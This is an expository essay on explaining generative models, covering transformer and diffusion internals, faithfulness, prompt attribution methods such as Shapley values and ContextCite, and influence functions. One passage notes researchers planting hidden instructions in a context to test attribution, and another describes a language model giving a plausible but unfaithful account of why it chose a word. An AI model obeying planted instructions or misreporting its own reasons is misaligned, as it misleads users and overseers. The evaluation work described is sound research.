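# Explaining the internal representations of generative models and explaining their outputs

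## What can be explained in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text, images or other data and then produces new examples of the same kind. The language models behind chatbots continue a text piece by piece, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a written description into a picture. A model computes millions of intermediate numbers between the request and the result, and the engineers who built it did not choose what most of them stand for. Research on explaining these models addresses two questions: why a model produced a particular text or picture, and what information the intermediate numbers contain and what they do. A good answer to either question can leave the other unanswered.

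### A prompt in a language model

A user gives a language model a text, called the prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "The letter on the sign was painted". Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for each part of this design. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block first moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including i, then uses these weights to sum the transformed vectors from those positions. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each block adds its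 result to the vector already at that position, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that gives every token w in the vocabulary a score s_w. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

Suppose "red" gets 0.30, "white" 0.25 and "black" 0.10, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. A random draw picks "red". The program appends it to the prompt, and the computation runs again for the next token. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with each token conditional on those before it:

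P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each stage offers something different to explain. One can ask whether the word "sign" in the prompt raised the probability of "red", or what the vector at "painted" carries at a middle layer. Ferrando and colleagues show that, since the final vector is a sum, every score splits exactly into direct contributions from each attention head and each feed-forward block. This split leaves out indirect effects, where one head changes what a later block computes. The next word is then drawn at random, so whether "red" or the nearly as likely "white" comes up depends on a random number from outside the network.

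The information in the vectors also changes with depth. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decodes the vectors at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into vocabulary tokens as if that layer were the last. Early layers decode to the token already at that position, middle layers decode to nothing recognisable, and the decoding shifts towards the next token only around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 make a similar transition at other depths. This decoding method fails in the middle layers, but they may still carry a great deal of information that the vocabulary cannot express.

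### A prompt in an image generator

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) gives the prompt "capital letter a" as an example of a request that leaves something open, because it does not mention a colour but the finished letter must have one. The paper studies Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a latent diffusion model, which has more parts than a language model. *DreamReader* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such systems, lists text encoders, a denoiser that runs many times, decoders and guidance mechanisms, and notes that research has often targeted one of these parts in isolation.

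The decoder is part of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses an image x into a much smaller array of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), which grows as the encoder's distribution over z, q(z | x), departs from a simple known distribution p(z), usually a bell curve. Because of this penalty, the autoencoder can generate new images on its own by decoding samples of z drawn from p(z). In latent diffusion, the autoencoder mainly saves computation, and the denoiser determines the contents of z.

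To train the denoiser, engineers take the code z₀ of a real image and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The share of noise grows with t. The network learns to predict the noise ε from z_t, t and the encoded prompt. Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, in this case 28 in total, the network estimates the noise in the array and the program removes part of it. The decoder then turns the final array into pixels. At any step, one can also subtract all of the estimated noise ε̂ at once, ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t, and decode the result to get a blurred prediction of the final picture.

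Each stage here also raises its own questions. *DreamReader* describes a method called Diffusion Lens, which examines the text encoder's intermediate states, before any of the prompt's content has become a picture. For the denoiser, one can ask which word shaped which region of the image, or what its 24 blocks hold at a given step. For the autoencoder, the question is how the picture changes when a single number in z changes, and for the starting noise, whether another draw would have given a blue letter.

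Yamamoto and colleagues tested when such open details become readable. They trained a verbalizer, a language model that receives activations (the vectors a network computes as it runs) and describes them in words, to answer questions about the image to come. At step 6 of 28, it answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the blurred forecast from the same step. The comparison somewhat favours the verbalizer, which was trained on about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs, while the vision-language model appears to have had no such training. But versions given no activations, or activations from a different image, consistently did badly, so the verbalizer was not simply guessing what pictures usually look like. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early. Accuracy on colour rose sharply between steps 6 and 13, which suggests that the letter's colour takes shape in the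 first half of the process.

### The chain in symbols

Both examples fit one scheme. Write c for the prompt, u for the sampling noise (the random numbers that select one output), h for the representation, meaning any intermediate state considered as carrying information, and x for the output. Then

h = H(c, u), x = G(c, u),

and p(x | c) is the distribution of outputs that results when c stays fixed and u varies.

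Noise enters language models and diffusion models at different points. A language model computes its first activations from c alone, then draws a token at random. Later activations depend on the noise only through the tokens already drawn. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, but nobody could list p(x | c) for whole answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ answers of twenty tokens. A diffusion model starts from noise, which affects every activation of the denoiser. The distribution p(x | c) never appears inside the model as a set of numbers, so the usual way to learn about it is to generate many images and count how many have a given feature.

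An explanation of a generative model can address a single output, the distribution of outputs, or an internal representation. For example, a thousand runs of the prompt "capital letter a" might give 400 black letters and 30 dark green ones. An explanation of one output would account for the dark green letter from run 517. An explanation of the distribution would show why black is common and green is rare. An explanation of a representation would describe what the denoiser's activations represent at step 6, in run 517 or in general, and might not refer to a finished picture. Explaining one of these may not explain another. If the word "garden" in the prompt raised the number of green letters from 30 to 100, that would explain a shift in the distribution but not why a particular run came out green.

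Schneider (2024) argues in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* that nobody could follow the reasons for every detail of a generated picture, which can contain millions of bits, whereas a yes-or-no classifier produces only one. He therefore distinguishes explanations of one attribute of an output, such as the tone of a text, from explanations of the whole. In practice, people who ask why a model produced an output nearly always want to know why it has a particular feature, and the answer need not cover its other features.

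### Latent variables, activations and what it takes to explain them

The symbol h covers two kinds of numbers with different origins. The code z of an autoencoder is a latent variable. The designers chose its size, the distribution it should follow and its role as the input from which the decoder builds the picture. The noisy arrays z_t of a diffusion model are part of the design in the same way. For the activations inside the denoiser's blocks, the designers chose only their number and location, and training determined the rest. Yamamoto and colleagues use separate symbols for the noisy latents and the hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, which causes no confusion for a standard transformer language model because it has no designed latent variable.

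With an autoencoder, p(z) is known, so an experimenter can draw a new code and expect a reasonable picture. Nobody specified a distribution for the activations of block 14, so an arbitrary change there may produce a vector that the network never computes in normal use. Knowing p(z) does not reveal what a code means, however. The penalty in the autoencoder's training is not defined in terms of colour or shape, so researchers still have to discover which single coordinate, if any, represents each property.

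Explaining a representation can mean several things. One is finding out what it encodes. If a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, can predict the letter's colour from the activations at step 6, then those activations encode the colour. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so finding out whether later steps use the colour requires an intervention, which means changing the activation during generation and checking whether the letter changes colour. Explaining a representation can also mean explaining how training produced it.

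Surveys group these tasks in different ways. Ferrando and colleagues put decoding what a representation holds and understanding how the network uses it under one heading. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists a model's inner representation and its development during training as separate objects of explanation. Work on development often needs a simplified setting. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) follows transformers as they learn from synthetic data. Early in training, only the first layers are active, and the network relies on which pairs and triples of tokens tend to appear next to each other. Gradually, the middle layers come to hold the deepest hidden structure of the data, and the later half of the network refines the prediction. Because the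 researchers designed the data, they could calculate every correlation relevant to learning, which nobody can do for text from the web. The finding is therefore precise for this small case, but only suggestive about large models.

### What one explains and what one needs access to

Explaining a model's outputs can require more than the outputs themselves, and its representations can sometimes be explained without access to its internals. Schwalbe and Finzel treat the object of an explanation and the access a method needs as separate properties, though they add that methods without access to internals usually aim to explain how a model processes its input. Schneider grades access from black-box (outputs and perhaps some probabilities) through grey-box to white-box (the whole model, its training data and its training procedure). Examples exist for each combination of object and access.

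*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) masks parts of the prompt to see which of them cause a characteristic of the output that a classifier can detect, such as an insulting tone. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) also concerns outputs but uses the model's internals. It builds on DAAM, a method that adds up the denoiser's attention weights to show which regions of a picture each prompt word influenced.

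An image generator's internal representations can be explained from its activations or from the images it produces. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) interprets the activations of the image generator FLUX. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features, and then collects the examples that activate each feature most. Kumarage and Saarela (2025), in *Explainability in Generative AI*, describe Concept Lens, a visual tool that uses the images instead. It is designed for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Concept Lens groups directions in the space of codes by how they change the images, such as by altering a facial expression, so that users can learn what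 the codes mean.

| Object of explanation | From prompts, codes and outputs | From the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Prompt counterfactuals: mask parts of the prompt and see when a property of the output disappears | Attention maps (DAAM): add up attention weights to link prompt words to image regions |
| Representation | Concept Lens: move through the space of latent codes and compare the images | Sparse autoencoder on FLUX: split activations into features and inspect what activates them |

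In the lower left cell, someone who varies latent codes does not have to read any activations but must be able to feed codes into the generator, which public chat and image services do not allow. Schneider notes that outsiders who study commercial systems cannot use many methods because they lack access to internals and training data. This leaves them mostly with the methods in the upper left cell.

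More access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better explanation. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* cautions that attention maps are not ground truth for where an object is, and treats them as a useful signal to check against the image. A map from deep inside the denoiser can look convincing and still be misleading about which word mattered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Schneider lists faithfulness and plausibility among the most important requirements for an explanation. A faithful explanation matches what the model computed, while a plausible one is understandable and compelling to its audience. In the earlier sign example, if someone asks the language model why it chose "red", it may answer that sign painters like red because it catches the eye. That is plausible, and perhaps true of sign painters, but it isn't faithful, because in this run a random draw selected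 "red" over "white". The model generates the explanation as a new output, token by token, like any other.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification of the content, and that a trace of activations would miss the point. This seems right for a pupil checking a chemistry answer, who wants reasons to believe it, but not when the question is about the model's own behavior. If a rejected applicant suspects that their surname swayed the model's assessment, a list of good reasons for rejection doesn't help, because the model may not have used them.

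Researchers test faithfulness less often than one might expect. *Explainable Generative AI* (Kumarage and Saarela, 2026) reviewed 63 articles, of which 18 were reviews and 45 were empirical studies. Most evaluations in the empirical studies used metrics, but many of those metrics measured the model's performance, such as its accuracy, rather than the quality of the explanation. The review lists 13 of the 45 studies as having explanation techniques that were not evaluated.

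### Single outputs or mechanisms

The literature does not agree on how to separate explaining outputs from explaining representations. Schneider's 2024 survey, an early attempt to treat generative models as a subject of their own, sorted methods mainly by how much of an output or conversation they explain, by the source they draw on (training data, model, training procedure or prompt) and by the access they require. It presents the distinction between understanding outputs and understanding representations as inherited from work on older systems. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) defines the field as understanding how inputs influence outputs, which leaves out representations. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025), a review for engineers who monitor machines and structures, includes both but ties them to scale, with local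 explanation concerning the generated content and global or mechanistic explanation concerning the model itself. This pairing does not hold up well, because an explanation of representations can cover a single activation in a single run, and an explanation of outputs can cover a pattern across a million of them.

The 2026 review by Kumarage and Saarela makes finer distinctions, separating output-oriented explanations (why a certain token, image region or object appeared), explanations of latent-space behaviour (the role of internal representations or of sampling) and explanations based on data and knowledge sources. This is the most useful of these divisions, though it has two problems. It groups sampling with internal representations, even though a language model samples each token after the network has finished computing the probabilities. Training data is also more an explanation than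 a thing to be explained, since it can account for an output or for a representation.

The review also covers only peer-reviewed work, found in an April 2025 search for papers with both an "explainable AI" term and a "generative AI" term in the title, abstract or keywords. It acknowledges that these criteria may have left out preprints and research under other names. Much of the work on activations is called interpretability and appears first as preprints, so the review is a better guide to explaining outputs than to explaining internal representations.

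Kumarage and Saarela also argue that explainability for generative models "cannot be defined as the justification of a single output". They reason that the popular tools for scoring input features come from work on classifiers, which give the same answer to the same input, while generative models draw their outputs at random over many steps and encode meaning in high-dimensional latent spaces. An explanation should therefore make clear how representations, chance and the prompt together shape the whole range of possible outputs. This argument has some merit, since someone who explains the one dark green letter without knowing that black is far more common has learned little about the model.

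As a definition, though, it excludes questions people have good reason to ask. The review also describes explainability as giving reasons for a particular output that humans can understand. It reports that developers want to understand mechanisms, while regulators and auditors want traceability and logs of how outputs came about, and care more about reproducibility than architecture. Clinicians, teachers and other users want help interpreting the output in front of them. Schneider adds the forensic questions of why a system that caused harm triggered a particular action, and whether the fault lay in the training, the data or the model. He suggests that in a patent dispute it could matter whether a generated solution copies an existing patent or follows by basic reasoning from what was already known.

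A particular output can be investigated even though generation involves randomness. If the prompt c, the settings and the noise u are recorded, running G(c, u) again returns the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An investigator can also change one word of the prompt, keep u fixed and compare the results. A judge who has to decide whether a picture copies a protected photograph needs an account of that picture, not a description of the others the model could have drawn.

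## Explaining an output by its prompt and training data

People who ask why a model produced an output often want to know which parts of the prompt or which training documents led to it. Attribution methods assign each part or document a score for its share of the responsibility. The scores depend on which property of the output someone chooses to measure, so the same word can score high under one choice and zero under another.

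### What to score

After the prompt "The letter on the sign was painted", the model in the earlier example gave "red" a probability of 0.30 and "white" 0.25. The simplest target is the log-probability of the generated token, log p(red | c). Suppose that deleting "painted" lowers "red" to 0.03 and "white" to 0.025, because the text can now continue in many ways that don't name a colour. The log-probability of "red" falls by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, a large effect.

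A contrastive explanation instead targets the preference for one token over another:

log p(red | c) − log p(white | c) = s_red − s_white

The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves the difference between the two scores. This difference is ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 with or without "painted", so the word's attribution is now zero. The word explains why the model was likely to name a colour but not why it gave red the higher probability. Both targets concern probabilities that the network computed, not the random draw that then selected "red".

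Much of a prompt may be text that the user never wrote. Schneider describes systems in which a separate program searches the web and adds the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores such added text, the context C, by its effect on p(R | C, Q), the probability of the whole response R to a question Q. Longer outputs can also be explained in part, so *ContextCite* also scores the context by its effect on a single statement in the response, using the probability of the statement's tokens given everything the model has written so far.

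That last condition can hide a cause. If the response gives a date in its opening sentence and repeats it later, the model can copy the repeated date from its own text, and the prompt sentence that supplied the date then gets little credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces influence through the generated tokens back to the prompt. Its graph links tokens, unlike the graphs of internal features covered in a later section. Tests on two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, checked the scores by perturbing the input. CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

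A property such as tone belongs to a whole output, not to a single token. The natural quantity to explain is its average over the outputs the model might give, E[g(x) | c], where c is the prompt, x is an output and g(x) is a classifier's rating of that output. Estimating this average requires generating many responses for each version of the prompt. The instruction "answer politely" might barely change the probability of a date but affect tone more than anything else in the prompt.

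Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, contributive attribution should find the misread sentence, while corroborative attribution may find nothing, because no sentence supports the claim. *MaxShapley* (2025) aims to divide credit among the sources behind a search engine's generated answer. It has a language model break the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. Those ratings may be a fair basis for paying publishers, but a source can fully support a point without having affected the model's answer.

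### Removing parts of the prompt

Number the parts of the prompt 1 to n, and let N be the full set. Let v(S) be the value of the chosen target when only the parts in S remain. Leave-one-out attribution compares the full prompt with the prompt minus one part:

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. They consider every subset S that lacks part i and average the change from adding it:

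φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials make φ_i the average change in the target when part i is added, taken over all orders of adding the parts one at a time. The scores of all the parts add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Both formulas require deciding what it means for a part to be absent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, but mention that they could be replaced with a placeholder instead. For models that need a value for every input, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two ways to fill in missing values. One averages over the values that usually accompany the features still present, and the other draws the missing values independently of those features. The two methods can give different scores for the same model and input.

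The computation required limits the choice of method. Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for each part, plus one for the full prompt. Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the parts, or 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) runs for a context of 98 sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids this by using a nearest-neighbour model for the attribution, for which Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute. The accuracy of the scores then depends on how well the nearest-neighbour model approximates the original.

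ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple model to a small random sample of subsets. It draws m random masks a₁, …, a_m, each a list of ones and zeros that marks which sentences to keep, and computes the probability f(a_k) of the original response under each. It then looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

(1/m) Σ_k [ logit f(a_k) − b − w · a_k ]² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

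where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. The logit is there because a weighted sum can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, a response usually depends on few of the sources, so the penalty lets the regression find good weights from fewer runs than there are sources.

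In one example, ContextCite used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated it with two measures that have since become standard. One removes the k highest-scoring sentences and records the drop in the response's log-probability. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes random sets of sentences and calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities. On question answering and news summaries with two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. They also planted hidden instructions in the context. When these changed the response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This last test is especially convincing because they knew what had caused the response.

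### Two sentences that each suffice

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The museum opened in 1912" and "Visitors first entered the museum in 1912", followed by a question about the opening date. Let v be the probability that the model answers "1912", given which of the two sentences are in the prompt. Either sentence is enough for the model to answer, so v(none) = 0 and v(first) = v(second) = v(both) = 0.9.

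Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that neither sentence mattered, even though the model could not have answered without at least one of them. The Shapley value averages a sentence's contribution over the two orders in which the sentences can be added. Adding the first sentence before the second raises the probability from 0 to 0.9, while adding it after the second leaves the probability at 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45, and by symmetry the second sentence also gets 0.45.

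A linear surrogate fitted to the four probabilities without the LASSO penalty also gives each sentence a weight of 0.45, with a constant of 0.225. It predicts 0.225 with neither sentence, 0.675 with one and 1.125 with both, which is impossible for a probability. Using the logit keeps predictions between 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the misfit, because no sum of two separate effects can describe a case where the second sentence adds nothing to the first.

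The Shapley result looks more sensible here, but two other prompts would produce the same scores:

| How the sentences work | v(none) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

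Leave-one-out correctly shows whether it is safe to cut one sentence in every row, while the Shapley values don't help with that question. For sharing credit between the sentences in the top row, the Shapley values give the right answer and leave-one-out is no help. The interaction between the sentences, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none), is −0.9 when either suffices, 0 when each adds half, and 0.9 when both are necessary. Calculating it for two sentences requires no extra evaluations of v, but a hundred sentences have 4,950 pairs, and three or more sentences can also repeat each other.

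Faster ways of computing leave-one-out scores produce the same zeros. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximated the scores by, among other things, replacing the original model with a smaller one, and found that smaller models gave less faithful scores. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) represent the removal of token i by a variable w_i that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (absent), and expand the target as a Taylor series around the full prompt. If the terms of the series shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, their algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε in about √(log(1/ε)) / ε runs, however long the prompt is. This is the first guarantee of this kind for one of these faster methods. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access could do substantially better.

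In the museum example, one can write the target as 0.9 · (1 − w₁w₂). Its derivative with respect to either dial is zero at the full prompt, so a gradient-based method would also give both sentences a score of zero. Liaw and colleagues warn that gradients and surrogates can fail when parts of the context interact, and their algorithm uses the higher terms. But it is designed to recover the leave-one-out values, which are zero here. The guarantee also depends on how one implements a half-removed token, and there is no consensus on how to do that. Liaw and colleagues reduce the attention that the token receives. They tested this on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards.

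### When the model already knows the answer

The second source of the date may be the training data. If the model learned during training that the museum opened in 1912, deleting the only sentence in the prompt that gives the date may not change the output, because no edit to the prompt can remove what the model has learned.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this situation deliberately. They trained copies of three language models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then compared the scores that ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and a fourth method, TracLLM, assigned before and after. Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from the texts used in the extra training and three from other texts. On a measure of ranking agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the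 top few passages, agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the response fell after the extra training, while scores from TokenShapley, which uses hidden states, changed much less.

The researchers also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the extra training texts. At best, 52% of the guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had to invent the rule for converting scores into guesses, which might have caused the poor result, but no threshold did noticeably better on the two smaller models. This is good evidence that a low score can't be used to tell whether a passage is irrelevant or the model had already learned its content.

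Trinh and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are "unfaithful" is more debatable. They hold that a passage which supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. But a low score is correct if the question is what would happen without the passage and the answer would stay the same. The scores mislead when a reader takes them as a measure of relevance, or uses them to discard a passage that a human checker would need to verify the answer.

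The same experiments include a real case like the museum example. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover all of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, so the remaining passages, alone or combined with memory, could partly replace them.

Trinh and colleagues also show that the standard measures give higher scores to methods that resemble them. LDS measures how well a method's scores predict the effect of random deletions, which ContextCite is fitted to predict. On questions about Wikipedia articles with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite got an LDS of 0.97 and TokenShapley 0.39. On the cybersecurity questions with Qwen3-32B, all four methods scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on a measure that combines accuracy with stable rankings, calculated for the top three passages. Different data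 and models explain some of that contrast, but a high LDS alone is weak evidence that a method has found the passages a correct answer needs.

### Linking words to image regions

Attribution for images can ask where in the picture a word had its effect. DAAM, the attention-map method from the previous section, answers this from inside the denoiser. In cross-attention, each position p in the image array has a query vector q_p and each word j in the prompt has a key vector k_j. The network computes how strongly position p draws on word j:

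a(p, j) = exp(q_p · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_p · k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The denoiser repeats this in many layers and heads and at every denoising step. DAAM enlarges all the resulting grids to the size of the picture and adds them up, which gives one heat map for each word.

Tang and colleagues, who introduced DAAM in 2022, checked the maps for nouns against the outlines of the objects in generated pictures. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area inside both the map and the outline divided by the area inside at least one of them. For other kinds of words, which often have no object to outline, they asked people to rate the maps.

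Good overlap shows that a map locates the object, but not that the word caused it to appear. The prompt "a man in a park holding a lead" may well produce a dog. The attention weights at the dog's position still have to add up to 1 across the prompt, so they fall on "lead", "park" or other tokens, even though the dog comes mainly from what the model learned about parks and leads. The text encoder also makes it harder to attribute an object to one word, because it mixes information between words before the denoiser receives them. The vector at "letter" in "capital letter a", for example, may also carry the meaning of "capital".

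Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results with text are a further reason for caution, because average attention weights performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. For an image, a more direct check is to delete the word from the prompt and generate again from the same starting noise. This measures the word's effect on the whole process, including effects that pass through other words, but deleting a word can change the layout so much that the two images no longer line up.

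### Tracing an output to training data

Prompt attribution varies the prompt while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training-data attribution estimates how the output for the same prompt would differ if the model had learned from other data. It can therefore explain why this model would output "1912" when no date appears in the prompt, while one trained on different texts might not.

The definition of data attribution resembles leave-one-out. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the attribution to a subset S of the training data as the difference in the behaviour of interest between a model trained on all the data and one trained by the same procedure without S. Here too one has to choose a target, which *Concept Influence* (2026) writes as a function φ of the model's weights, such as the loss on a set of test texts.

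Retraining a large model once for every document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the difference with influence functions. Suppose the trained weights θ̂ minimise the average loss over n examples, and give one example z a small extra weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

To first order, the weights move by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule then gives the effect on the behaviour:

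I(z, φ) = dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is −I(z, φ)/n. An example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour. The Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights.

The estimate can be close to the true change, as in a model with a single weight θ. Let θ be the average of ten numbers, with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z, and suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. Here H = 1 and ∇L = 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing 14 changes the average by −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4. The estimate is close because one number in ten is a fairly small part of the data and the loss is quadratic.

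Language models do not fully satisfy either condition. Their training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations such as the widely used EK-FAC. The score for a group of documents is also just the sum of their individual scores, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes, because the scores come from a first-order approximation. Adding them can count near-duplicates more than once, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. As with the sentences in the museum example, if two web pages both give the opening date, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both could stop the model from giving the date.

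Researchers test attribution scores by removing training data and retraining the model. Most papers use a version of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), in which they train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predict how well its model performs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on half of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. It also compares removing the highest-scoring examples with removing the same number at random, which is a sensible control because losing any data can make a model worse.

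Single examples are harder to test because their effect is small compared with the random variation between training runs. *Better Hessians Matter* retrains several times on each subset to average out this variation. *LoRIF* (2026) trains pairs of models with the same starting weights and data order, so that only the missing example differs. Testing 50 examples this way with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences. This would be infeasible for a current commercial model, so the tests that justify the method come from models thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

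Even at this scale, the best method for text is unclear. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with samples of weights near the trained ones. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, this method predicted the effects of retraining less well than EK-FAC. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

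Part of this conflict probably comes from the difference between documents that support a statement and documents that cause the model to make it. BM25 is good at finding documents that contain the same fact as the output, so it will do well on a benchmark that counts those documents as correct. It may not do well on a benchmark that retrains the model, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere or learned something less obvious from documents that use different words.

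In *PXGen*, Huang, Weng and Yang (2025) show that an image generator can accurately reproduce a picture it was not trained on, so similarity between a picture and an output is not enough to establish influence. They trained a variational autoencoder on 4,000 handwritten zeros and then gave it about 56,000 other digits. For each digit, they measured how far its code lay from the distribution the autoencoder samples from, and how accurately the decoder rebuilt the picture. The decoder rebuilt some handwritten ones accurately, even though their codes were unusual and the training data contained no ones.

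Huang and colleagues also compared PXGen with VAE-TracIn, which tracks how the loss changes during training. PXGen chose a more varied set of six representative zeros and ran at least a hundred times faster. For this comparison, they did not retrain the autoencoder without the chosen pictures, so PXGen gives better evidence about what the autoencoder can represent than about which pictures shaped its outputs. An artist who believes that a generator learned from their work would need the second kind of evidence.

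### The limits of scores that add up

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which makes them easy to present as a full account of an output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this property, together with another common one, can make scores useless for some purposes. Their result applies to a model f with input x, and to any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution μ of inputs:

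Σ_j φ_j(f, x) = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain models that behave differently near x, which neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the region that the question is about. Under these assumptions, some models have the same scores at x but behave in opposite ways around it. No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee a better result than random guessing about that behaviour, because its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two possibilities add up to at most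 1.

Two models with a single input illustrate this. Let x = 1, and let the baseline be uniform between 0 and 2. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 2 − x both output 1 and both average 1 over the baseline, so any complete method gives the input a score of 0 for both models. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The score is therefore no help with algorithmic recourse, where someone wants to know which way to change their input to get a better result.

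Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the task exactly and then testing it directly. For example, to learn whether increasing x raises the output, one can run the model many times at slightly different values of x and compare the outputs. They find that such repeated evaluation can outperform more complex attribution methods. It requires more runs when the question covers a larger region, and the results apply only to the question the test was designed for.

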